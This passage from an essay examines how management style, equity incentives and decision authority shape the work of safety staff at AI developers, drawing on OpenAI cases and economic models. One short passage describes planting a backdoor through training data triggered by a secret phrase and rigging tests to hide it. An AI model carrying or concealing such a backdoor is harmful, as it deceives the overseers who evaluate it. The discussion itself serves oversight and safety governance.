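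This is a good argument for giving someone the final say, but it doesn't show that the person should be the chief executive. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also complains that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. A company could settle disagreements quickly whether the chief executive or an independent body had the final say.

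The argument also concerns what staff do after a decision. It would justify disciplining an engineer who secretly disabled a release she had unsuccessfully argued against, but not punishing her for having argued or for writing down that she still disagrees. A manager who makes fast decisions needs objections early, when they are easiest to act on.

### Safety staff can be wrong too

An evaluator might make a model look weak by giving it a badly designed test, or make it look dangerous by counting a lucky guess as a skill. She may also have reasons to prefer one result. Alarming results can help her publish papers and win a bigger team, and reassuring ones can please the people who decide her pay. She might have strong political views about AI, a friend at a rival company, or a relative whom a foreign government can threaten. Most people can be swayed by such pressures, including those who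 care about safety.

The worst case is deliberate tampering. Someone with access to training data could teach a model to behave badly in response to a secret phrase, and someone who runs the tests could make sure they don't detect the tampering. A second reviewer and records that nobody can alter are sensible protections against both. They also help honest staff show later what they did.

Most of this applies equally to managers. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to prefer a reassuring result, and he can put pressure on more people than an evaluator can. If a company checks safety staff because they have private interests, it also has reason to check anyone who wants to overrule them. Logging changes to test results protects a company from self-interested evaluators, but not from a more powerful executive who is allowed to rewrite the conclusion.

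It is also a mistake to punish someone because their warning was wrong. Suppose investigating a warning takes two days of work, and a real warning prevents a loss equivalent to 1,000 days. Investigating is worthwhile even if only one warning in a hundred is real, since the company would use 200 days to save 1,000. Penalties for false alarms would save some of those 200 days, but they would also discourage staff who are unsure from speaking up, and people who have found a new danger are usually unsure. A company can still penalise people who invent results, but it needs evidence beyond the error itself that they knew the results were false.

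### What other dangerous industries do

In October 1935 an experienced crew took off in the prototype of Boeing's B-17 bomber after forgetting to release a lock that held its control surfaces in place. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two of the men on board. The US Army's pilots responded by writing checklists, which are now compulsory throughout commercial aviation.

Skilled, committed people still forget steps, especially when tired or in a hurry. The same is true of a safety team on the night before a release, so a manager has good reason to insist that every evaluation follow a written procedure. The US military goes further with nuclear weapons and doesn't allow anyone to be alone near them, however reliable that person is.

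A research head who cites these industries should also consider that they rely on neither goodwill nor obedience. Their procedures bind senior people as well as junior ones, so a captain has to go through the checklist even if he finds it tedious. American airline crews can report many of their own accidental mistakes to a scheme run by NASA and avoid a penalty from the regulator. At NUMMI, the car plant with the highly detailed procedures, workers could pull a cord to stop the production line when they saw a problem.

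Safety research also differs from flying an aircraft because much of it is new. A checklist helps a team repeat a test that people understand, but it is much less useful for finding a danger that nobody has thought of. A manager who judged staff only by the checklist would reward them for repeating known tests and not for finding new dangers.

### Control that people accept

If strict rules are sometimes necessary, managers need to know how to impose them without losing much commitment. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Schnedler and Vadovic studied when a minimum requirement provokes less resentment. In their model, workers feel guilty about giving less than their employer expects, and they infer those expectations from the controls the employer chooses.

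In a simple version, a worker loses one point for each point he gives his manager, and feels guilt equivalent to losing two for each point he falls short of what he thinks she expects. He therefore gives exactly what he thinks she expects. He might think she expects 25 points if she leaves him free, but only 5 if she imposes a minimum of 5. Imposing the minimum would then reduce what he gives from 25 points to 5, even though he isn't angry with her.

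A control therefore does less harm if it reveals less about what the employer expects of a particular person. Schnedler and Vadovic thought people would be more likely to regard control as legitimate when it isn't aimed only at them, or when it protects something the employer already owns. Access logs that cover all personnel meet the first condition. A locked storeroom meets the second, since it suggests that the employer doesn't want to lose stock and reveals little about how hard she expects people to work. In laboratory games that tested both predictions, control reduced voluntary effort less when either condition was met.

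These were games with small stakes, so they can't show how much resentment a real security programme would cause, but they do suggest which measures are least likely to cause it. A two-person rule for copying model weights covers everyone with access and protects something that plainly belongs to the company. Requiring one outspoken engineer to get her messages approved does neither, so it is more likely to cause resentment unless there is specific evidence against her.

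### Protecting secrets or punishing disagreement

The security argument for strict control is about limiting who learns secrets. If an engineer tells the head of safety that a release is reckless, and both already have access to the results, nothing has leaked, so the danger of theft gives the company no reason to punish the engineer.

A company can write rules that protect its secrets without barring criticism. A confidentiality agreement prevents staff from revealing a technique. Protecting model weights does not require a non-disparagement agreement, which prevents staff from criticising the company whether or not the criticism contains anything secret. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

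Vague secrecy rules are harder to judge, because they can discourage people who have no intention of breaking them. Suppose the company catches a careless engineer with probability p, but also wrongly punishes a careful one with probability q. Being careful no longer guarantees safety, so the advantage of being careful falls from pL to

(p − q)L

If losing her job would cost an engineer $200,000, and the company catches 10% of careless disclosures and never punishes careful people, being careful saves her $20,000 on average. If the company also punishes 5% of careful people, being careful saves her only $10,000, and she can expect to lose $10,000 from having sensitive conversations even when she is careful. Her safest choice is then to say as little as possible to outside evaluators, which may be the opposite of what the company asked her to do.

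Doubling the penalty would double both figures, so it would deter useful conversation as well as carelessness. Clearer rules or a named person who can approve a disclosure in advance would reduce q without weakening the penalty for real leaks. A security chief who wants severe penalties therefore has an especially strong reason to write precise rules.

The hardest cases arise when someone who disagrees with the company also shares information outside it. A serious leak by a critic is still harmful, so the company can reasonably punish it. But the company should be able to show that it would have punished an employee who agreed with it for the same disclosure. According to Financial Express, OpenAI says it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for mishandling information. The three dispute this.

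## The case that incentives and authority matter more than style

People who think that incentives and authority matter more than style would look first at researchers' contracts, rivals' launch dates and who can stop a release, and only then at what the researchers' managers are like. A researcher with a patient manager and sensible rules can still keep a worrying result to herself because most of her wealth is in company shares and nobody she could tell has the power to delay the release. Another who has sold her shares and knows that the company will act might report the same result within the hour, even if her manager is brusque.

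### Pay that arrives later

AI developers pay people partly in shares, or options to buy shares, that staff earn gradually, or "vest". SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a guide for employees, describes the usual pattern at technology companies as vesting over four years, with nothing earned in the first twelve months. In its example of a 20,000-share award, someone who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, and someone who leaves after two years forfeits half. OpenAI's terms may vary by award.

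Staff at leading AI developers have made very large sums by selling shares. In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer, an organised sale that lets staff of a private company turn their shares into cash. According to the Chinese business site 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, and the rest received about $8.3 million on average. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, reported a further sale of about $7 billion in August 2026, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June. None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees, so they don't show how much a typical evaluator has at stake.

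Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company lets them. In the 2025 sale, OpenAI excluded anyone who had held their shares for less than two years. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has since said that the company won't go public in 2026, so staff will depend on tender offers for longer. According to 李's *IPO前再套现*, former employees could also sell in the August round, which makes leaving less costly.

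A rising valuation makes unvested shares harder to give up. Suppose a researcher would forfeit shares worth $2 million at the August price if she left. OpenAI is reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If it succeeds, and the new shares don't dilute hers much, hers will be worth about $3.3 million. Even a researcher who has lost confidence in the company has a financial reason to wait another year.

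### What speaking up costs, and what rivals offer

The cost of raising an unwelcome concern is roughly

r(1 − s)U

where U is the value of her unvested shares, r is the chance that speaking up costs her the job, and s is the share of U that another employer would replace. With $2 million unvested, a 5% risk and no other offers, the expected cost is $100,000. If a rival would replace 80% of the shares, it falls to $20,000. Legal protection against retaliation, where it works, reduces r.

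Outside demand for AI researchers is very strong. 36氪 reports that Meta and others began poaching aggressively in 2024, sometimes with pay packages above $100 million, and presents OpenAI's share sales partly as a defence against this. Offers of that size presumably go to a few top researchers, and a specialist in safety cases may have fewer employers to choose from. The demand probably makes it easier to leave than to complain. Someone who leaves quietly remains attractive to every other developer, but the next employer may hesitate if the departure followed a public row or a dismissal for mishandling secrets.

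Tender offers can also make staff less financially dependent on their employer. Founders traditionally resist early share sales because they worry that rich employees will work less hard, and rich employees also have less to fear from a manager. If incentives matter most, long-serving staff who have already sold shares should speak more freely than recent hires who can't sell yet. Comparing the two groups would be a good test of this view because they often work for the same managers.

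A safety researcher stands to lose influence as well as money, and a rival that matches her shares can't give her a say in whether her present employer releases its next model. Gladstone AI, a company that interviewed more than 200 experts for a report on AI risk commissioned by the US State Department, spoke to employees of the leading developers. Its chief executive told Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, that many of those with concerns expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. The interviews were anonymous and the report argued for government action, so his account doesn't establish how common the worry was. It also concerns going public, which is riskier than telling the head of safety.

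### OpenAI's exit agreements

A clear case of a company using money to keep staff silent came to light in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, it forbade them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

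Employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. Ordinary vesting gives an employee a reason to stay quiet until her next shares vest. The exit agreement gave her a reason to stay quiet for the rest of her life, even after she no longer had a manager.

Altman replied within days that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, according to the statement in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He added that he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Vox then published leaked documents. Altman had signed one of them, an April 2023 document that set up the holding company for employees' equity and gave OpenAI sweeping powers over it. Gizmodo's *How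 OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents as a sign that he did know about the provision. His signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the passage.

OpenAI began rewriting its exit paperwork, and Altman invited worried former employees to contact him to have their agreements changed. Later that month, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and removed that promise from its standard exit paperwork.

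The threat seems to have worked without anyone carrying it out. In the same week, Kahn (2024) reported on a different dispute at the company in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. His sources would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. The agreement hadn't silenced them completely, but anonymity made their accounts less credible. A considerate line manager could have done little about this, since she would have had to sign the same papers when she left.

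### Competition between developers

Executives respond to incentives as well. One employee told the Gladstone researchers that their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow its work on more powerful systems. OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation came with a memo from its research chief, Mark Chen, about faster training and shorter release cycles, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Shorter cycles leave less time between a finding and the deadline for acting on it.

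Competition can decide whether a company acts on a safety finding, whatever its management style. Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw that gives a release a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a month's delay would fix it. The expected damage is $500 million, so society should want the delay. But if the company would have to pay for only a fifth of any damage, waiting saves it $100 million on average. If it would also lose $200 million of business to a rival during that month, it does better to release. If a regulator made every developer fix the same flaw first, the company might lose only $50 million by waiting, and then it would wait, even though the evaluator's work and manager were the same.

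The one-fifth figure is made up, and a developer that expects a disaster to destroy its reputation might expect to bear far more of the loss. Some customers also prefer careful suppliers. Still, an executive who follows this arithmetic doesn't have to be a bully to ignore a warning, and may sincerely thank the evaluator before releasing the model anyway.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over those four years.

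Less than a year later, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to this. The team got its computing power from the regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

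The promise was also vague. One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 10% of the 2024 total and 5% of the 2025 total.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. They said that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough political capital to win the argument over chips. Another source said the trouble had existed from the start.

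Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of computing power. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

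A company can have good reasons to move chips from speculative research to testing. But OpenAI had made the team a public promise, and the team had no way to enforce it. The team's two leaders were among the company's most senior researchers and believed in the work, so unsympathetic management within the team is unlikely to have been the problem. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although it did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

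OpenAI has continued to reorganise. In September 2024 it set up a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's stated mission that advanced AI should benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had closed the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation", according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026). The merger of safety and research followed in July 2026. Chen reported that the safety teams would answer to an executive named Mia Glaese, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety. The disputed report about the Preparedness team appeared a few weeks later.

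A researcher who has watched several teams disappear may reasonably doubt that hers will last through a long project, and start a shorter one instead. Reorganisations don't prove that a company does less safety work, though, since the same people may carry on under another name.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why the person with the right to decide may not control the decision. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide (on a release, for example), from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. A boss with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and they want roughly the same thing, she will usually accept his recommendation, which gives him real authority without any formal authority.

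In their model, the boss and the subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. She succeeds with probability E and he succeeds with probability e. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only he finds out, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. He gains b when his favourite goes ahead, and his best level of effort satisfies

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

where g′(e) is the cost to him of a little more effort. The more likely she is to know enough to decide for herself, the less he gains from finding anything out, and the less he tries.

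This seems to contradict the economists' case for checking people, in which more monitoring produces better behaviour. Aghion and Tirole explain that in a monitoring model, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and the boss only has to catch it. In their own model, the subordinate has to discover something that neither of them knows yet. Safety work includes both kinds of task, so close control could help ensure that someone really ran forty standard tests but damage the search for new dangers.

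Authority also affects whether people share what they know. Suppose a subordinate has information that would help his boss investigate. If she learns enough to choose for herself, he gets only a fraction β of the benefit his preferred option would give him. If she stays ignorant, he gets that option with probability e, so he tells her only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.5, he will speak up when β is 0.7 and keep quiet when it is 0.3. He keeps quiet, even though nobody has threatened him, because he expects her to use the information for ends he doesn't share.

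Evaluators probably have a good deal of real authority over technical questions, such as whether a borderline transcript shows a dangerous skill, because few executives can judge this themselves. They have much less over the release date, because executives know more about customers and rivals, and the two groups' goals are further apart on that decision. Time pressure just before a launch is unlikely to help the evaluators. Aghion and Tirole show that a hurried boss checks less and accepts more of what her subordinates propose, and at that stage the proposal is usually to launch.

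A company may not be able to give its safety staff formal authority. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority stays at the top, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and that subordinates have only the informal authority the boss lends them. If this is right, a safety team keeps its power to block a release only as long as its superiors choose to respect it.

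That is one reason to place some power outside the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements also limit what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A right to publish is weaker than a right to delay a release, but it doesn't depend on an evaluator getting on with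 a manager.

### A small model of effort

A simplified model shows how much authority could matter to commitment. A researcher chooses her effort e, between 0 and 1, and finds a problem with probability e. The company acts on the finding with probability a. If it does, she values the result at B, because she cares about preventing the harm. Effort costs her ce²/2, so each extra hour is more tiring than the one before. Her expected gain is

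eaB − ce²/2

A little more effort adds aB to her expected benefit and ce to her cost. She does best where the two are equal, which gives

e = aB/c

If B and c are both 1, her effort is 0.8 when the company acts on 80% of findings and 0.2 when it acts on 20%. Her effort falls by a factor of 4, but the chance that she finds a problem and the company acts on it (e × a) falls by a factor of 16, from 0.64 to 0.04.

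Her salary doesn't appear in the formula, because she gets it whatever she finds. A manager's kindness makes no difference either, unless it changes a, B or c. If it made the work less of a strain and cut c from 1 to 0.8, effort in the company that ignores most findings would rise from 0.2 to 0.25. To bring effort back to 0.8, the manager would have to cut the strain to a quarter of what it was.

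The model can also include the risk to the researcher's shares. Suppose she reports every problem she finds, and each report carries an expected personal cost k, measured on the same scale as B. Her best effort becomes

e = (aB − k)/c

as long as this is positive. With k at 0.2, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in the company that acts on most findings. In the company that acts on few, it falls from 0.2 to zero. She would rather not know, since a discovery would oblige her to take a risk for very little.

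The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out motives that psychologists consider important. People look into odd results partly because they are curious, or because they think a good scientist should. If finding a problem is worth 0.2 to her whatever the company does with it, and k is zero, her effort in the company that acts on few findings doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Collaborative managers hope to protect that motive. Some people also work harder when others ignore them, because they think better evidence will win the argument. They are right only if better evidence raises a, and after enough failures they may conclude that it doesn't.

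### How style changes authority

One reply is that *a* depends on management style. Managers who punish bad news act on less of it, partly because they hear less of it.

Suppose a finding must pass through three managers to reach an executive who always acts on what she hears. If each manager passes on 93% of findings, about 80% reach her. If each passes on 58%, about 20% do. This accounts for the whole difference between the two companies in the effort model, without any change to contracts, salaries or decision rights. Each manager in the second company may think she is sensibly filtering out weak results.

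Aghion and Tirole allow for this too. A boss who deals with many subordinates over a long period can build a reputation for overruling them only when it really matters to her, which encourages them to make more effort. She keeps all her formal authority but chooses not to use some of it. This is very close to what supporters of collaborative management recommend, and it explains why one arbitrary decision can do a lot of harm, since everyone who hears about it expects to be overruled more often. But the reputation has to be worth more to her than getting her way on the next decision, and it may not be when a launch could decide the company's future.

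Managers also write contracts. OpenAI's exit agreements secured compliance by threat, which makes them coercive oversight as well as an incentive, so it would be odd to count them only as evidence against the importance of style. Some of the disagreement is about whose style matters. The style of the people who draft the contracts and allocate the chips may matter much more than a team leader's.

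OpenAI's dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni are hard to use as evidence for either side. The three researchers say the company's very public communications about the firing made colleagues afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Financial Express reported that OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising concerns. If colleagues did become more cautious within a week, the cause can't have been a change in vesting or in who decides on releases. It might have been the way the company spoke about the dismissals, which is a matter of style, or the reminder that people can lose their jobs, which is an incentive.

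Management style can't raise the share of safety findings that are acted on beyond what the people at the top allow. If the executive who makes the decision would act on only one finding in five, that share won't rise even if the managers below her pass on every finding. A manager in that position might help the team more by getting the executive to agree, before the tests begin, on which results would delay the release.

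## How safety work differs from ordinary employment

Much of the evidence on management style comes from students playing for points, callers raising money and pilots saving fuel. Safety staff differ from these groups in ways that could make coercion either more or less harmful. Their successes are hard to see, and their mistakes mostly hurt people outside the company. Many presumably took the job for its purpose, and some think AI could kill everyone, although large share awards are also an attraction. Safety staff also have colleagues and reputations outside the company.

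### Accidents that don't happen

A fundraising company can measure its work by counting pledges, but a safety team succeeds when an accident doesn't happen, and a careless team can avoid accidents by luck. Suppose a careful team lets a serious accident through in 1% of releases and a careless team in 3%. Over ten releases, the careful team has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless team has a 74% chance. After ten clean releases, an executive who initially thought the two kinds of team equally likely would be only 55% sure that hers was careful.

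*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with past disasters and argues that developers mistake good scores on standard tests for safety. One of its examples is a model that American health providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. The model estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Less had been spent on Black patients for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were worried about bias. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have exposed this fault.

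People can also adjust a measure when they dislike its result. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and then changed core assumptions in its risk model. Kroll and colleagues write that about two and a half years later, after rates had risen, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

### Counting completed evaluations

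*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. Its main result is that rewarding the part of a job an employer can measure draws effort away from the part the employer can't. Its example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and good writing. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her geography students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

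In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her time between a measured task and an unmeasured one. She will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and doesn't mind how she splits it. The job is worthless without the unmeasured task. They prove that the best contract in this case pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

Suppose an evaluator is willing to spend 10 hours on a new model. She can run tests or read the transcripts closely, and the value of her work is the hours she spends on one multiplied by the hours she spends on the other. On a fixed salary, she splits her time evenly, as her manager asks, and the value of her work is 5 × 5 = 25. Now the manager offers a bonus for each completed evaluation. Time spent reading would reduce her bonus, so she stops reading and works two extra hours running tests. She completes more than twice as many evaluations,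 but the value of her work falls to 12 × 0 = 0.

Few evaluators would stop reading entirely, because most care about what the transcripts contain. The article also covers this case, in which a person spends time on an unrewarded activity until the next hour of it is worth no more to her than the reward she gives up. Say the first hour of reading is worth nearly 10 to her and each further hour is worth 1 less. On salary alone, she works 16 hours, reading for 10 and running tests for 6. With a bonus of 4 for each hour of testing, she stops reading after 6 hours. If she also works 2 hours longer, she spends 12 hours running tests, so the test count doubles while reading falls by 40%.

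Threats have the same effect as bonuses here. The coercive manager in the biological-risk example, who brings up missed deadlines in performance reviews, pressures staff to deliver the file on time but not to get its contents right. This kind of coercion is therefore more harmful in safety work than in a job where the employer can measure nearly everything that matters.

However, Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer should forbid more outside activities when performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission loses money whenever he makes a personal call, so his employer can let him decide when to make one. A salaried official doesn't lose pay this way, so his employer has more reason to restrict personal calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to this problem. Following this reasoning, a developer could refuse to pay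 evaluators by the test and also ban them from consulting for other companies in the afternoons.

An AI developer could also split the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. One team could work to meet a target number of standard tests while another, on a fixed salary, looked for unforeseen dangers. But the person who runs a test is often best placed to notice something odd in it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that employers can't always separate speed from attention to detail. If running tests makes it easier to read the results closely, rewarding staff for the number they run does less damage and may even help.

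### Other people bear the harm

Safety research depends more on commitment than a job like flying does, because self-preservation gives the researcher little reason to be careful. A pilot who skips a check is on board the aircraft, whereas a safety researcher who misreads a result shares the danger with everyone else, and most of the people it might hurt have never heard of her.

Financial losses are also less likely than usual to correct bad management. A restaurant that bullies its cooks loses customers when the food gets worse, but a developer that threatens its evaluators into rushing may gain financially because other people would bear most of the damage from a flawed model. For the same reason, the developer may release a flawed model rather than wait.

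Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations shift responsibility down to whoever is nearest to the accident. In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle, then struck and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over when the mostly self-driving system failed, a task people do badly. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". An evaluator who has to sign a rushed report risks becoming one. She might respond by adding honest caveats, or by not looking closely at things she would then have to sign for.

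The public benefits when a company stops a tired engineer from skipping a safeguard, whether or not she feels trusted. The danger to outsiders gives companies equally good reason to enforce precautions strictly and to avoid punishing people who report that the precautions have failed.

### Working for a mission

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, study people who value their organisation's success for its own sake, such as doctors who want to save lives. In their model, a worker's effort is

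e = b + m

where b is the bonus for success and m is what success is worth to her personally. Effort here is also the probability of success. If success is worth V to the employer and the worker has no good offers elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is

b = (V − m)/2

or nothing, if the worker cares about success at least as much as the employer does.

Let V be 0.5. For a worker with little interest in the mission (m = 0.1), the best bonus is 0.2 and her effort is 0.3. For a more interested worker (m = 0.3), the best bonus is 0.1 and her effort is 0.4. As in Bénabou and Tirole's model, a simple comparison of workers would wrongly suggest that bonuses do harm, because the worker with the smaller bonus works harder.

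Under the same formulas, changing the mission can reduce a worker's effort and lead the employer to pay a larger bonus. Suppose the keener worker joined to make models safe but comes to believe that her real job is to get them released. Her m falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and her effort falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The employer's best response is to double her bonus, but that raises her effort only to 0.3. Besley and Ghatak expect staff to lose motivation like this when a donor or a new government imposes a change of mission. In one of their examples, the employer does better with a mission halfway between its own ideal and the worker's, because the compromise raises effort and reduces the bonus.

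The model doesn't include threats and takes people's motivation as given, so it can't show that coercion destroys motivation. It does suggest that staff who care most about the mission have the most to lose when an unexplained order makes them doubt that the company wants to know the answer, because they may lose their main reason for trying. Mission-driven staff also need less pushing, so a threat has less to add. Coercion therefore probably does more harm to safety staff than to people who are there for the money.

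Besley and Ghatak warn that an organisation is harder to change when its staff agree on its mission. Researchers attached to long-term theory might resist a sensible move to testing current models, and a manager might have to insist. Devoted staff may also put up with bad treatment for the sake of the work, so a coercive manager could see good results for some time and think her methods were working.

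### Colleagues outside the company

Many safety researchers want the respect of people outside their organization. They publish, go to conferences and build on methods from other laboratories. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) tried to estimate how much pay scientists will give up for the freedom to do this. He compared job offers made to the same person, using postdoctoral biologists who had several. Comparing jobs held by different people would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

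*Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes (Williams, 2015), reports that Stern had data on 164 job offers to 66 researchers. Employers with a scientific orientation, such as those that let researchers publish or continue their earlier projects, offered about 20% less pay. The pattern also held among jobs outside universities. If AI researchers placed the same value on freedom to publish, a job that paid $400,000 with that freedom would have to pay $500,000 without it.

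Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need in jobs that did and didn't allow publishing. The answers varied a great deal, and some people seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The more able scientists cared more about publishing. A secretive developer could therefore hire people who don't mind secrecy, but it might end up with weaker researchers. The sample is small and covers only life scientists at the start of their careers, who may have wanted publications mainly to get a better job later. The method also has to assume that all the offers were equally serious.

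Scientists may also want to choose their own methods. Williams sets out a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which a company that keeps the right to overrule its scientists has to pay them an extra

(1 − q)z

where q is the chance that they would have chosen the company's preferred method anyway, and z is what it costs them to work on something else. If q is 70% and z is $100,000, control costs the company $30,000 per scientist. Whether this is worth paying depends on how close the work is to a product. Take a drug that needs ten successful stages and will then be worth $10 billion. If each stage has an even chance of success, getting through the first is worth only about $20 million, because nine remain, while getting through the last is worth the full $10 billion. Close direction makes more sense at the end. By the same reasoning, a developer has more to gain from directing the final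 tests before a release than from directing exploratory research on alignment.

An unexplained ban on discussing their work deprives safety researchers of conversations with outside colleagues, which a telephone fundraiser never had. Those colleagues also make a bad manager somewhat less harmful, because a researcher may keep up her standards for the sake of peers who can judge her work better than her manager can. But secrets can leak through the same friendships, and some experts have worried about chats at parties for this reason. Secrecy does both more harm and more good here than in most jobs, so managers have more reason to say exactly what is secret and why.

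### When staff think everyone could die

Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction can consider even a small risk of it far more important than keeping a job. If a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80,000. An engineer who believes she can save that many lives in expectation by stopping the release will not be deterred by dismissal or any other penalty a company could lawfully impose.

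A company that relied on threats might silence safety staff with moderate doubts but continue to hear from those most certain of disaster. Its executives would then have an inaccurate view of what the safety staff think.

One objection is that believing that the stakes are very high can distort people's judgement. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 100,000, the expected number of deaths falls from 80,000 to 800, and there is no record of past extinctions to show which estimate is right. An engineer who is sure how bad a disaster would be may also become too sure how likely it is. She might then publish a dangerous technique to prove a point, or alter a test result to stop a release. A company is right to forbid both, even if she is sincere.

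Kroll and colleagues reject this way of thinking altogether. They argue that talk of hypothetical future systems distracts from how accidents happen in real ones, and they cite a criticism that people who worry about extinction have settled on "a narrow set of technical solutions". Their objection seems too sweeping when applied to safety staff, because looking for signs that a current model is hiding an ability is useful whether one fears fraud or extinction.

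High stakes can also lead managers to cut corners, especially if they think a less careful rival will win otherwise. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives examples from the Cold War. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to get it back into service sooner. The submarine later sank with its crew, although the cause is still disputed. At Chernobyl, managers put off a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their quotas, which left the late shift with a hazard it didn't recognise.

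Extreme beliefs therefore make threats less effective and firm limits on what one person can do alone more important. This conclusion rests on arithmetic and analogy, which can't show how often such beliefs change what safety staff do.

### Columbia and Boeing

Aerospace engineers also do work in which success is invisible and a mistake can kill other people. In January 2003, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. The head of the mission management team stopped an approach to the military after asking around and finding no official requirement for the pictures. The shuttle broke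 up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote in an email that the refusal was wrong and bordered on irresponsible. He mentioned the posters around NASA that read "If it's not safe, say so". He never sent the email, and told the board that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

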